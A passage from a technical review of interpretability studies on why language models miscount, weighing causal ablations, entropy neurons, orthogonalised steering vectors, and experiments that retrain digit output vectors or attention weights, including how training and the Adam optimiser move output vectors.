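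They compared the probe with a subspace found by Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which selects directions by their effect on the model rather than by what they predict. The original version, by Geiger and colleagues, takes the part of a hidden state that lies in a candidate subspace and copies it from one run into another. It adjusts the subspace until the output changes in the way a hypothesis about the computation predicts.

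Fadnavis and colleagues deleted the subspace instead of copying it. They started from random perpendicular directions and adjusted them by gradient descent for 400 steps, keeping the model's weights fixed. At each step, they set the state's components along those directions to zero and measured the loss on the correct answer. They evidently minimised the negative of this loss, since they describe the search as maximising damage and report negative final losses. Their formula minimises the loss itself, which would find directions that are harmless to remove.

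Four directions were enough to reduce Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 42% to zero. The table compares them with other four-dimensional subspaces at the same layer.

| Subspace removed | Average angle to the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0° | 42.0 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Directions to which the loss is most sensitive | 85.3° | 5.0 |
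| Date probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Random | 87.6° | 0.04 |

The angle between the probe and the DAS subspace is close to the value expected for random subspaces. The squared cosines of the principal angles summed to 0.0056, compared with 0.0069 expected by chance (p = 0.68). Probes from all 26 layers gave nearly the same angle.

The DAS result held in larger models and in a second model family. Fadnavis and colleagues removed 25 random subspaces from each of the two smaller models and 20 from each of the larger ones.

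| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | DAS subspace removed | Random subspaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51.0% |

Smaller tests on Gemma 2 2B used other tasks. On 25 single-digit additions, removing a DAS subspace cut accuracy from 100% to 32%, while removing the probe directions had no effect. On 60 questions about moving along a number line, accuracy was only 20% before any directions were removed. Removing the DAS subspace cut it to zero, while removing the probe directions instead raised it 6 points above that baseline.

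The study compares a probe with a subspace that affects the model's answers, and none of these angles involves an output vector. It therefore gives evidence about whether the model uses decodable information, but only indirect evidence about whether the output head reads it.

The evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from the ablations rather than the angle. The directions of greatest variance are almost as far from the DAS subspace as random ones are, yet removing them lowered performance by 18.5 points. No one could have predicted from the angles alone which subspaces mattered. Fadnavis and colleagues prove that a large angle to the subspace a model uses implies a small ablation effect, but their proof assumes that hidden states vary equally in all directions. The average states for the 365 dates don't meet that assumption, since their effective dimension was only 11.5. As with probe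 directions and logits, the states' components along perpendicular directions can be correlated.

The study's results also depended on the kind of removal. Mean projection, which deletes the directions between the average states for different dates, lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, while LEACE raised it by one point. If both removed all linear information about the date, the damage from mean projection probably came from removing other information along the same directions. This supports the view that Gemma didn't need the probe's version of the date at that layer.

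An accurate date probe is less impressive than an accurate count probe, since the date appears in the prompt and the model doesn't have to compute it. In Pythia 1.4B, a date probe reached an R² of 0.956 before the model had any training.

### Damage from unusual states

It is less certain that the DAS subspace carries the computation of durations. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it took away 19.4% of the state's length, compared with 4.1% for a random subspace and 3.1% for the probe directions, so the random control disturbed the state much less. Removing the directions of greatest variance is probably a fairer comparison, and it did nearly half as much damage as removing the DAS subspace. Fadnavis and colleagues also report that the DAS effect was 1,050 times the random effect, but this ratio divides 42 points by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

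The size of the damage suggests that the ablation did more than remove information. The loss on the right answer rose by 69, so its probability fell by a factor of about 10³⁰. A model that gave equal probability to all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of only 12.5. In one test, the altered model never began its answer with a number. Because the search looked for the directions that were most harmful to set to zero, it may have favoured those with a large constant component. Mean ablation, which sets a component to its average instead of zero, would show how much of the effect remains when that constant is kept.

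However, accuracy stayed at 100% on 80 sums and 80 counting sequences, and the model's top next token stayed the same on 17 of 20 ordinary sentences. Accuracy did fall, from 37.5% to 27.5%, on questions about removing some items from a group.

The subspace may carry, in part, a cue from the wording that the answer should be a number of days. The learned features closest to it at layer 1 respond to forms of "to be", which are part of the questions' wording. When the questions compared dates in a different wording, removing the same subspace roughly halved accuracy, from 17.5% to 8.5%. If the subspace contained the whole duration computation, changing the wording shouldn't have reduced the effect of removing it.

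### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Conversely, a direction can change the output while barely affecting any logit directly. If the output vectors span the whole space, no direction is exactly perpendicular to all of them, but the output head may still shrink some directions almost to zero. These directions form its near-null space, which in GPT-2 Small covers about a dozen of the 768 dimensions.

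In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the last feed-forward layer that write almost entirely into this space. These "entropy neurons" have large output weights even though training penalises large weights, which suggested that they do something useful.

They work by lengthening the state before the final normalisation. In the toy model from the beginning, the third coordinate has no weight in either answer's output vector, and the logits of "3" and "4" are 2.5 and 2.0. If the third coordinate grows until the unnormalised state is twice as long, normalisation halves the other two coordinates. The logits become 1.25 and 1.0, so "3" still ranks first, but its probability falls from 0.62 to 0.56.

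To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss. They did this once with the final normalisation recomputing its scaling factor as usual, which gives the neuron's total effect, and once with the factor held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects on the loss were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total, in some cases only a small fraction of it. The researchers found similar neurons in other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

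Later studies confirm the mechanism but show that not every learned feature in the near-null space has much effect on entropy. In GPT-2 Medium, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing three such neurons changed the entropy of the predictions much more than the loss. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied learned features in the near-null space and found that some shifted the entropy far more than random features did, while others had a negligible effect.

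Entropy neurons may sometimes affect the answer itself. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Compared with removing random neurons, removing entropy neurons more often changed whether the model relied on the prompt or on its memory.

In a counting task, this mechanism could raise or lower the probability of the model's top digit, but it couldn't change which digit ranks first, because it rescales all the logits together. A count stored only in the near-null space of the last layer would therefore do little to correct a wrong answer.

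### Steering perpendicular to the output vectors

Directions at earlier layers can change an answer in more ways, because they can also change what later layers compute. Researchers test this by adding steering vectors. To rule out a direct effect on certain words, they first make the steering vector perpendicular to those words' output vectors.

Gupta (2026), in *Liar, Liar*, works out the projection. Because the final normalisation comes between the state and the logits, each output vector first needs a correction, which multiplies in the gain and removes the component along the final state. If the rows of a matrix A are the corrected vectors of the chosen tokens and A⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the new steering vector is

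v⊥ = v − A⁺Av

v⊥ is the closest vector to v that has no direct effect on the chosen tokens' logits when added in small amounts. Any change in those logits must come from later layers. Gupta proposes measuring what fraction of the original steering effect remains with v⊥. But v⊥ can directly raise the logits of words outside the chosen set, such as synonyms, so the remaining effect doesn't always come from later layers.

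Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, ran a version of this experiment with models that choose among 15 software tools. To steer a model from one tool to another, they added the average hidden state for requests that need the second tool minus the average for requests that need the first. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this made the model name the target tool on 56 to 78% of tool pairs.

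They then removed the steering vector's components along all 15 tools' output directions and rescaled it to its original length. In three models, 92 to 100% of the successful switches still occurred at the middle layer where steering had the greatest advantage over simply pushing along the target tool's output direction. At the last layer, at most 2 of 210 pairs switched. Random vectors of the same length switched at most 3 of 210 pairs at any layer tested.

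At the last layer, a vector perpendicular to the tool names' output vectors had almost no effect on which name the model wrote, as the geometry predicts. In the middle of the network, an equally perpendicular vector changed the choice almost as effectively as the original vector. These results are strong evidence that a cosine of zero means different things at different depths. The direction that Garcia's layer-2 count probe found in Qwen3-8B could likewise affect the output even if its cosine with the output vectors is near zero.

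*From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) gives a weaker example, involving style. Xu built a vector that makes models explain things by analogy, then removed its component along the output vector for "Imagine". This shortened the vector by only 1 to 5%, but that corresponds to a cosine of 0.14 to 0.31 between the two vectors, many times the chance level. The remaining vector still raised the average rating of Gemma-2-9B's explanations from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Because Xu removed only the "Imagine" component, the steering could still have worked partly by promoting other words that introduce analogies.

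Later layers may turn quite different added vectors into similar final states. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors added at most of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B shifted the average final state in similar directions. A vector added at the last layer produced a clearly different shift.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), Nadaf studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's antonym, without examples in the prompt. Even vectors that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time gave incoherent words when Nadaf applied the output head to them. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable with the logit lens only around layers 28 to 32. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded although the lens didn't find the answer at any layer. But Nadaf applied the lens to runs without steering,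 so it may have failed only because the model hadn't identified the task. The incoherent words are better evidence that the vectors act through later layers.

### When removal misses information that a model uses

A model may use a direction even if removing it changes nothing, because another part of the network can perform the same function. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022), a study of how translation models handle idioms, notes that higher layers could recover information that an ablation removes lower down. This may also have happened with the date probe. The implementation notes in *When and How Long?* suggest that the ablation affected only one token position. If so, the date remained available at its own position in the prompt, and later attention layers could have retrieved it.

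Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give an example in which removal was clearly misleading. They studied small models that reason by feeding hidden vectors back into themselves before they answer. One variant used these vectors when they were present. When the researchers copied the vectors from one problem into a run on another, the output moved strongly towards the first problem's answer. Yet deleting the vectors raised the variant's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 30.8% to 39.1%, because it did better by another route without them. The deletion result alone might have suggested that the vectors were useless.

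Adding a direction can reveal an influence that removal misses. For counting, a researcher could move the state along the encoding direction by the amount that corresponds to one more item and check whether the answer changes from "3" to "4". If it does, the model can respond to the direction, but it may not normally do so. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Nadaf cites, found that steering can work through pathways that are otherwise dormant. The evidence would be more convincing if the answer also changed when the researcher replaced only the state's component along the encoding direction with its value from a real passage about four cats. That replacement keeps the component within its normal range, although its combination with the rest of the state may still be unusual.

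## Retraining output vectors and attention weights

Step 4 of the counting argument is that misaligned output vectors cause the wrong answers. The most direct way to test this is to retrain part of a model and keep the rest fixed. Garcia did this in two separate experiments on Qwen3-8B, retraining the output vectors of the nine digits in one and the weights that control attention in the other.

### Nine retrained output vectors

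The digits' output vectors contain 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 numbers, out of about 620 million in the output head. Garcia trained them on prompts labelled with the right answer and tested them on 600 new prompts per task.

| Task | Original vectors, digits only | Retrained vectors, digits only | Retrained vectors, all tokens | Rounded probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting items in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% | 98.7% |
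| Counting a letter | 49.3% | 98.0% | 57.7% | 96.8% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100.0% | 56.0% | 100.0% |

"Digits only" is the digit-restricted accuracy defined earlier. The figures for all tokens come from separate training runs, in which the correct digit also had to score higher than the strongest non-digit token. On addition, this retraining lowered the model's accuracy across the whole vocabulary, which was 88.7% before any retraining.

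Under the digits-only rule, accuracy on new prompts in other models was 92.0% for Mistral-7B, 58.2% for Qwen3-14B and 31.4% for Pythia-410M. Garcia also reports 93.8% for Qwen3-8B on an older set of test prompts, but warns that this figure isn't comparable with the 60.7%.

A nine-way linear probe also chooses the highest of nine dot products with the final state, so training the nine vectors on labelled counts amounts to fitting a probe and storing its weights in the output head. Garcia even describes the main method as ridge regression in one of the follow-up tests. If the count is decodable from the final state, the training should work to some extent whatever caused the original errors. Garcia nevertheless treats the improvement as causal confirmation that misalignment was the problem.

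For example, the same training could use the output vectors of nine unrelated words, with "apple" standing for one item, "chair" for two, and so on. If the model had to choose among those words, their trained vectors should do about as well as the trained digit vectors, because the hidden states are the same. That result would not explain why the model had failed to answer with digits.

Retraining would also repair errors with other causes. If the digit logits followed the count but a bias favoured "3", training could remove the bias. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in counting letters to later components that suppress a correct answer, much as Venkatesh found with repeated words. New output vectors could correct those errors too, as long as the count stayed decodable. An experiment could better separate bias from misalignment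 by keeping the original vectors and learning only one constant per digit, nine in all. If that restored most of the accuracy, the fault was bias; otherwise, misalignment would be a better explanation.

Two of Garcia's controls don't help separate these explanations. In one, Garcia assigned the trained vectors to the wrong digits, and accuracy fell to 14.0%, below the 17.0% of the unmodified model in that test. Any classifier fails if its labels are shuffled, so this confirms only that the vectors had learned the count. In the other, Garcia changed nine vectors that belonged to non-digit tokens. Accuracy didn't improve, and under the digits-only rule it couldn't have, because the digits' logits hadn't changed.

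Results on other tasks also fit the idea that retraining installs a probe, because the gain was smaller where probes were less accurate. On questions with single-digit answers from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, probes were right 30.0% of the time, and retraining raised the model's accuracy from 20.0% to 28.0%. On maths word problems from GSM8K, probes were right 15.8% of the time, and retraining raised the model's accuracy from 9.6% to 12.8%.

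The exception is MMLU, where retraining the vectors for A, B, C and D lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%. Garcia takes this as a sign that MMLU has no readout bottleneck. However, training could have kept the original vectors, so the 15-point drop mostly shows that the new vectors generalised poorly from 3,000 questions.

Retrained digit vectors didn't transfer well between kinds of prompt either. Vectors trained on synthetic prompts cut accuracy in chat format from 91% to 45.6%. Vectors trained on natural-language prompts reached 65.2% on kinds of items not in their training data, but 18.0% on synthetic prompts, where the original vectors had scored 20.7%. Such poor transfer is normal for a probe fitted to one distribution, but harder to explain if the output head had a single fault that nine corrected vectors would fix.

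Sunnam and colleagues made a similar repair to the unembedding matrix using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to it. Their "probe-informed" version improved single-digit counting by up to 80% across six models while updating about 0.001% of the parameters. They also report that the models kept their general capabilities, which matters because every other use of digits relies on the same digit vectors. But as a test of cause, the repair has the same weakness as Garcia's, and guiding it with a probe ties it even more closely to decodability.

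### Errors that remained after retraining

In counting items, new vectors reached 60.7%, and a longer fit with the Adam optimiser reached 67.5%. If misaligned vectors were the whole problem, the new ones should have matched the probe's 98.7%. Competition from the other 150,000 or so tokens, which is Garcia's explanation for the remaining gap, can't explain these figures because those tokens weren't allowed as answers. Retraining 59 vectors instead of nine also gave exactly 67.5%, but this isn't informative because the extra fifty belonged to tokens that the test ignored.

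Part of the gap probably comes from the hidden states. The probe that reached 98.7% read an early layer, while output vectors can read only the final state. A ridge probe had an R² of 0.993 at layer 2 and 0.974 at the last layer. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 9 and errors were normally distributed, rounding the probe's predictions would give the right count about 98% of the time at layer 2 and about 80% at the last layer. Garcia also found that 84% of the variance in the final states occurred among prompts with the same count. The figure was 56% for the list-length task, where retraining nearly reached the probe's accuracy.

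The errors were also uneven across counts:

| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after retraining | 92% | 100% | 80% | 51% | 40% | 37% | 31% | 49% | 72% |

Garcia attributes this pattern to the digits' ranks in the original model's vocabulary, where "1" ranked higher than "7". But "9" recovered better than "4", "5", "6", "7" or "8", even though it ranked lowest.

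The fitting method may be a better explanation. If ridge regression is fitted to predict 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others, and the average states for different counts lie along a line, then with only three counts the best linear prediction for the middle one is one third on every prompt. The middle count never scores higher than both its neighbours, even when it is the right answer. Middle counts do worst in Garcia's results too. High counts do worse than low ones, which fits the crowding that Bai and Mehrotra found among the hidden states for high counts.

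These results don't set a firm limit on what nine vectors can do. The logistic classifier that identified the count perfectly from final-layer states has the same form, plus one constant per digit. But pointing each digit's vector at the average state for its count gave only 43.3% accuracy. A good readout must discount other variation in the states, so the best output vectors needn't point along the averages.

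### Free generation and the length of the vectors

In free generation, where the model can write any token, the retrained vectors scored 0%. Garcia explains that the model starts to reason in words instead of giving a digit, and that each new token produces a new hidden state that the repair doesn't cover.

A further test suggests that the retraining itself stopped the model from writing digits. On 2,000 prompts with up to eight tokens of output, the original model wrote a digit in 99.7% of its answers, and 25.5% were right. With the retrained vectors, it never wrote a digit. Training that compares only digits with one another does nothing to keep their logits high relative to other tokens. If the targets were 0 and 1, the new logits would mostly fall in that range, far too low for a digit to be chosen over an ordinary token with a logit of 10 or more. When Garcia blocked all non-digit tokens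 during generation, accuracy was 59.2%, close to the 60.7% in the main test.

The original model therefore fails in two ways. It ranks the digits in the wrong order, and it ranks all of them below spaces and line breaks. Garcia separated the two problems by multiplying the digits' vectors by a constant, which changes their lengths but not their directions. Doubling the average length from 1.455 to 2.91 raised accuracy across the full vocabulary from 0 to about 26.5%, compared with 26.8% among digits alone on the same prompts. Tripling the length gave no further improvement.

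This is good evidence that the complete failure across the full vocabulary doesn't depend on the angle between the digits and the count, because the cosines were the same before and after. Garcia goes further, saying that the digits' short vectors entirely explain why other tokens outscored them. But adding a large enough constant to all nine logits would have had the same effect, whatever the vectors' lengths. The digits' vectors were also only slightly short. Lengthening them by 13% would have brought them to the vocabulary's average of 1.638, but the smallest increase Garcia reports is 100%.

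### Retraining attention

Garcia next left the output head unchanged and applied LoRA to the attention layers' query and value weights. Queries help determine which earlier positions a token attends to, and values determine what information it takes from them. After 200 steps of training 7.67 million parameters, the correct digit ranked first in the whole vocabulary on 91.7% of counting prompts. Accuracy was 83.1% in free generation on a mixture of counting and addition.

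So the original digit vectors, which Garcia had described as misaligned with the count, could read it out once the hidden states changed. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the bottleneck is a property of the output head's weights. At most, misalignment describes the relation between the head and the hidden states it receives, and training can repair that relation by changing either one.

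The layer-2 cosine was 0.0089 before the repair and 0.0070 after, both below the chance average. These two values alone give no indication that the model went from failing to answering most prompts correctly.

Garcia replies that the retraining did not change the early encoding of the count but repaired its route to the output. At the last layer, the R² of a ridge probe rose from 0.974 to 0.998, and the right digit's median rank in the vocabulary improved from 55,980 to 1. The higher R² means that the final state carried a cleaner count after retraining, which implies that the original state was part of the problem. The improved rank adds less, because the digit that ranks first at the last layer is the model's answer. Neither result measures an angle. An earlier experiment with LoRA on all the attention weights raised the cosine to 0.052 and reached 84% when restricted to digits. Comparing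 the cosine between the final-layer encoding direction and digit contrasts before and after training would test the geometric account much better.

Garcia's results also cast doubt on the claim about routing when he tried to show that queries and values were the correct place to intervene. The table gives the results for one training seed, ordered by the correct digit's rank at the last layer.

| Weights retrained | Rank of the right digit | Right in free generation |
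|---|---|---|
| Keys | 1 | 49.5% |
| Queries and values | 9 | 63.5% |
| Queries | 14 | 67.0% |
| Attention output | 22 | 87.0% |
| Values | 229 | 68.0% |
| Feed-forward layers | 3,384 | 96.0% |

Garcia acknowledges that the result was the opposite of what the test was meant to prove. The proposed explanation is that feed-forward training adds general capacity, while query and value training repairs the route to the output, so only query and value training improves the digit's rank.

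The reported ranks do not fit this explanation. A model that always picks its highest-scoring token can write the right digit only if that digit ranks first at the step where the model writes it. The feed-forward version wrote the right digit on 96% of prompts, so the rank of 3,384 must describe some other position or some other kind of prompt. A model might, for instance, write a space before the digit. Across the six versions, better ranks went with lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.94. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single seed, but it contradicts Garcia's statement that improvements in rank cause improvements in generation.

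The rank can mislead in another way. On addition, before any retraining, the right digit scored higher than the other digits on 95.0% of prompts, but its median rank in the vocabulary was 21,186. That rank mainly reflected how digits in general scored against other tokens.

### How training moves an output vector

Garcia attributes the near-right angles to the kinds of text in which digits usually occur. Garcia also claims that orthogonality is a stable fixed point of training, so that a vector stays orthogonal once it becomes orthogonal. A worked example shows why this second claim fails.

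By the gradient formula given earlier, plain gradient descent changes token t's output vector in proportion to the sum, over training positions, of

(yₜ − pₜ)x

where yₜ is 1 if t comes next and 0 otherwise. If "4" comes next and had a predicted probability pₜ of 0.1, its vector moves by 0.9x, towards the final state x. If another token comes next, it moves by −0.1x, away from it.

Suppose that some training passages end with a count from 1 to 9, all equally common, and that the model gives every digit a probability of 1/9 whatever the count is. Let the state's component along the count direction be c − 5, where c is the count. The average pull on digit k's vector along that direction is then

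average of (yₖ − 1/9)(c − 5) = (k − 5)/9

The vector for "9" receives a pull of 4/9, the vector for "1" a pull of −4/9, and the vector for "5" none. These pulls exist even when all nine vectors are perpendicular to the count direction, because the sum doesn't depend on the current angle. They increase linearly from "1" to "9", which is the pattern needed to read a number off one direction. Training on such passages would therefore start to build a proper readout even if the cosines were initially zero.

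The pull is weak if such passages are rare. At one position in a million, it would be a millionth as strong on average, though a trillion tokens of text would still contain a million examples. Dates and lists contribute to the same sum, and they may push the vectors in other directions if the state's component along the count direction varies there too. The vectors stop moving along that direction when the model's errors no longer correlate with that component, which need not happen at 90 degrees.

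Convexity gives a more general reason to doubt the fixed-point argument. With the hidden states held constant, the training loss is convex in the output vectors, so it has no poor local minima where gradient descent could get stuck. If the orthogonal output vectors were a stationary point, no other output vectors would fit the training text better. They would then be orthogonal because reading out the count does not lower the loss on that text.

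Garcia's measurements also suggest that the model did not start at a stable fixed point, since training moved it away easily. The right digit's average probability was 0.009 before training, so 1 − p was close to its maximum and each labelled example had a strong effect on training. After 300 steps of training the nine vectors, the probability was 0.440.

The best evidence for the training-data part of Garcia's account is a comparison of two kinds of fine-tuning. Training the digits' vectors on counting prompts raised their average absolute cosine with the probe direction from 0.0074 to 0.0280, and accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5%. After 3,000 steps on sums such as "3+4=7", the cosine was 0.0096, an increase of only 0.0009, and counting accuracy fell to 18.0%. More digits in the training data therefore don't help unless they depend on a count, as the gradient formula predicts. The answer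 to a sum doesn't depend on how many items a passage contains, so the errors should correlate little with the count direction.

The same comparison also shows how little can be learned from the size of the cosine. After training on counting prompts, the model answered about half of them correctly, yet its cosine was 0.0280, still below the 0.032 that Garcia cites as evidence of misalignment. In another run, retraining turned the digits' vectors by about 40 degrees on average. Most of a turn that large must be in directions other than the probe's, as expected, because each update is a sum of hidden states, not probe weights.

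Real training uses Adam or a similar optimiser, which complicates the link between how rare a context is and how much it matters. Adam divides each coordinate's update by a running estimate of the size of its past gradients, so even a near-zero gradient can move an output vector substantially if it always points the same way. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026), a study of how models forget during retraining, demonstrates this effect. In models trained on Korean text, the output vectors of tokens that rarely or never occurred in it received small but consistent gradients, which Adam turned into nearly full-sized steps. Freezing the output-vector entries with the smallest gradients prevented 31 to 51% of the forgetting in five models.

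Adam can also weaken rare, strong gradients. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses a simplified output layer with one adjustable number per token. When a rare token appears, Adam-like methods divide its large gradient by a running estimate that is also large, which shrinks the upward step. This biases the token's predicted probability downward, which plain gradient descent does not do. The probability settles at 77% of the token's true frequency if the token appears at regular intervals, once per averaging window of the running estimate, and at about 3% if it appears a tenth as often.

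Neither result applies directly to counting, because digits are common tokens and only the counting contexts are rare. Adam's running estimate of gradient size for a digit's output vector mostly reflects dates and lists, and Adam scales the gradient from counting passages by the same factor as every other gradient in that coordinate. Counting passages may change the vector only slightly, by an amount that depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

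### Output heads during pretraining

Exchanging output heads between training checkpoints is a cleaner causal test than fitting new vectors, because neither head is fitted for the comparison. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) applies this test to models that suddenly lose an ability they had learned. At five points where this happened, the old head stayed accurate on the new hidden states, while the new head was inaccurate even on the old states. The update to the head had therefore caused the loss of accuracy. Garcia's experiments include no earlier head that could count, so this test isn't possible there.

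He and colleagues tracked output heads throughout pretraining. In three Pythia models, the output vectors reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through, and probes were more accurate than the models' own answers at about that time. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The information was therefore decodable before the model read it out, but ordinary training quickly closed the gap, and both the probe and the model were perfect by step 2,000.

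The speed of that repair depended partly on the head's learning rate. When He and colleagues trained small models of 31 million parameters that differed only in this rate, the models with higher rates closed the gap between probe and output sooner. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so a low rate delayed readout without much lasting harm. They trained each model only once, and larger models may behave differently.

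Some gaps lasted until the end of training, including those on tasks with numbers. When asked which of two numbers was greater, the fully trained Pythia-6.9B ranked the right one higher 63% of the time, while a probe was right every time. A probe on the untrained model already scored 86%, probably because it had learned a value for each number from the number's own token, so He and colleagues don't conclude that the model had computed the comparison. But the output head from another checkpoint was right 82% of the time when applied to the trained model's final states. That head came from ordinary pretraining, so at least some of the information could be read out with digit vectors that hadn't been fitted to the task.

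Their grammar tasks test whether the output vectors alone can explain the model's errors. The model had to choose between forms such as "likes" and "like" after two kinds of relative clause, "the author that admires the senators" and "the author that the senators admire". Both kinds used the same verb pairs as answers, and probes were perfect on both. But the model chose correctly 75% of the time after the first kind and 91% after the second. Because the output vectors were identical, the difference in accuracy must come from the hidden states.

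Garcia suggests that a gradient bottleneck during pretraining might also produce the misalignment. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes the output head as such a bottleneck, because the training error has one entry per token in the vocabulary but the gradient that reaches the hidden state has only d entries. Godey and Artzi found that 95 to 99% of the error's norm is lost during backpropagation through the head. Garcia wonders whether models therefore learn to write the count in a direction that they never learn to read.

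No small change to the hidden state could correct the part of the error that disappears. A passage about four cats still pulls the state towards the vector for "4" and away from the vectors of the tokens that the model wrongly preferred. The output vectors lose none of the error, since each one receives its full update, (yₜ − pₜ)x. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (Murugan, 2026) makes this point about the output vectors and tests it in a very small model. Removing the supposedly lost part of the error from the head's own updates raised the validation loss from 2.26 to 2.89, so ordinary training had been using it.

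Murugan also questions whether the compression harms the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that models of about 2 billion parameters learned more slowly with lower-rank output heads, but a low-rank head also restricts which predictions a model can make. In a model of 2.3 million parameters, Murugan halved the rank of only the signal returning to the hidden states, which raised the loss by 0.06, compared with 0.18 when the rank of the head itself was halved. This result may not hold in models a thousand times larger. Even if the bottleneck slows training in large models, it affects the returning signal for every token, and neither study measured whether it turns count directions away from the output vectors for digits.
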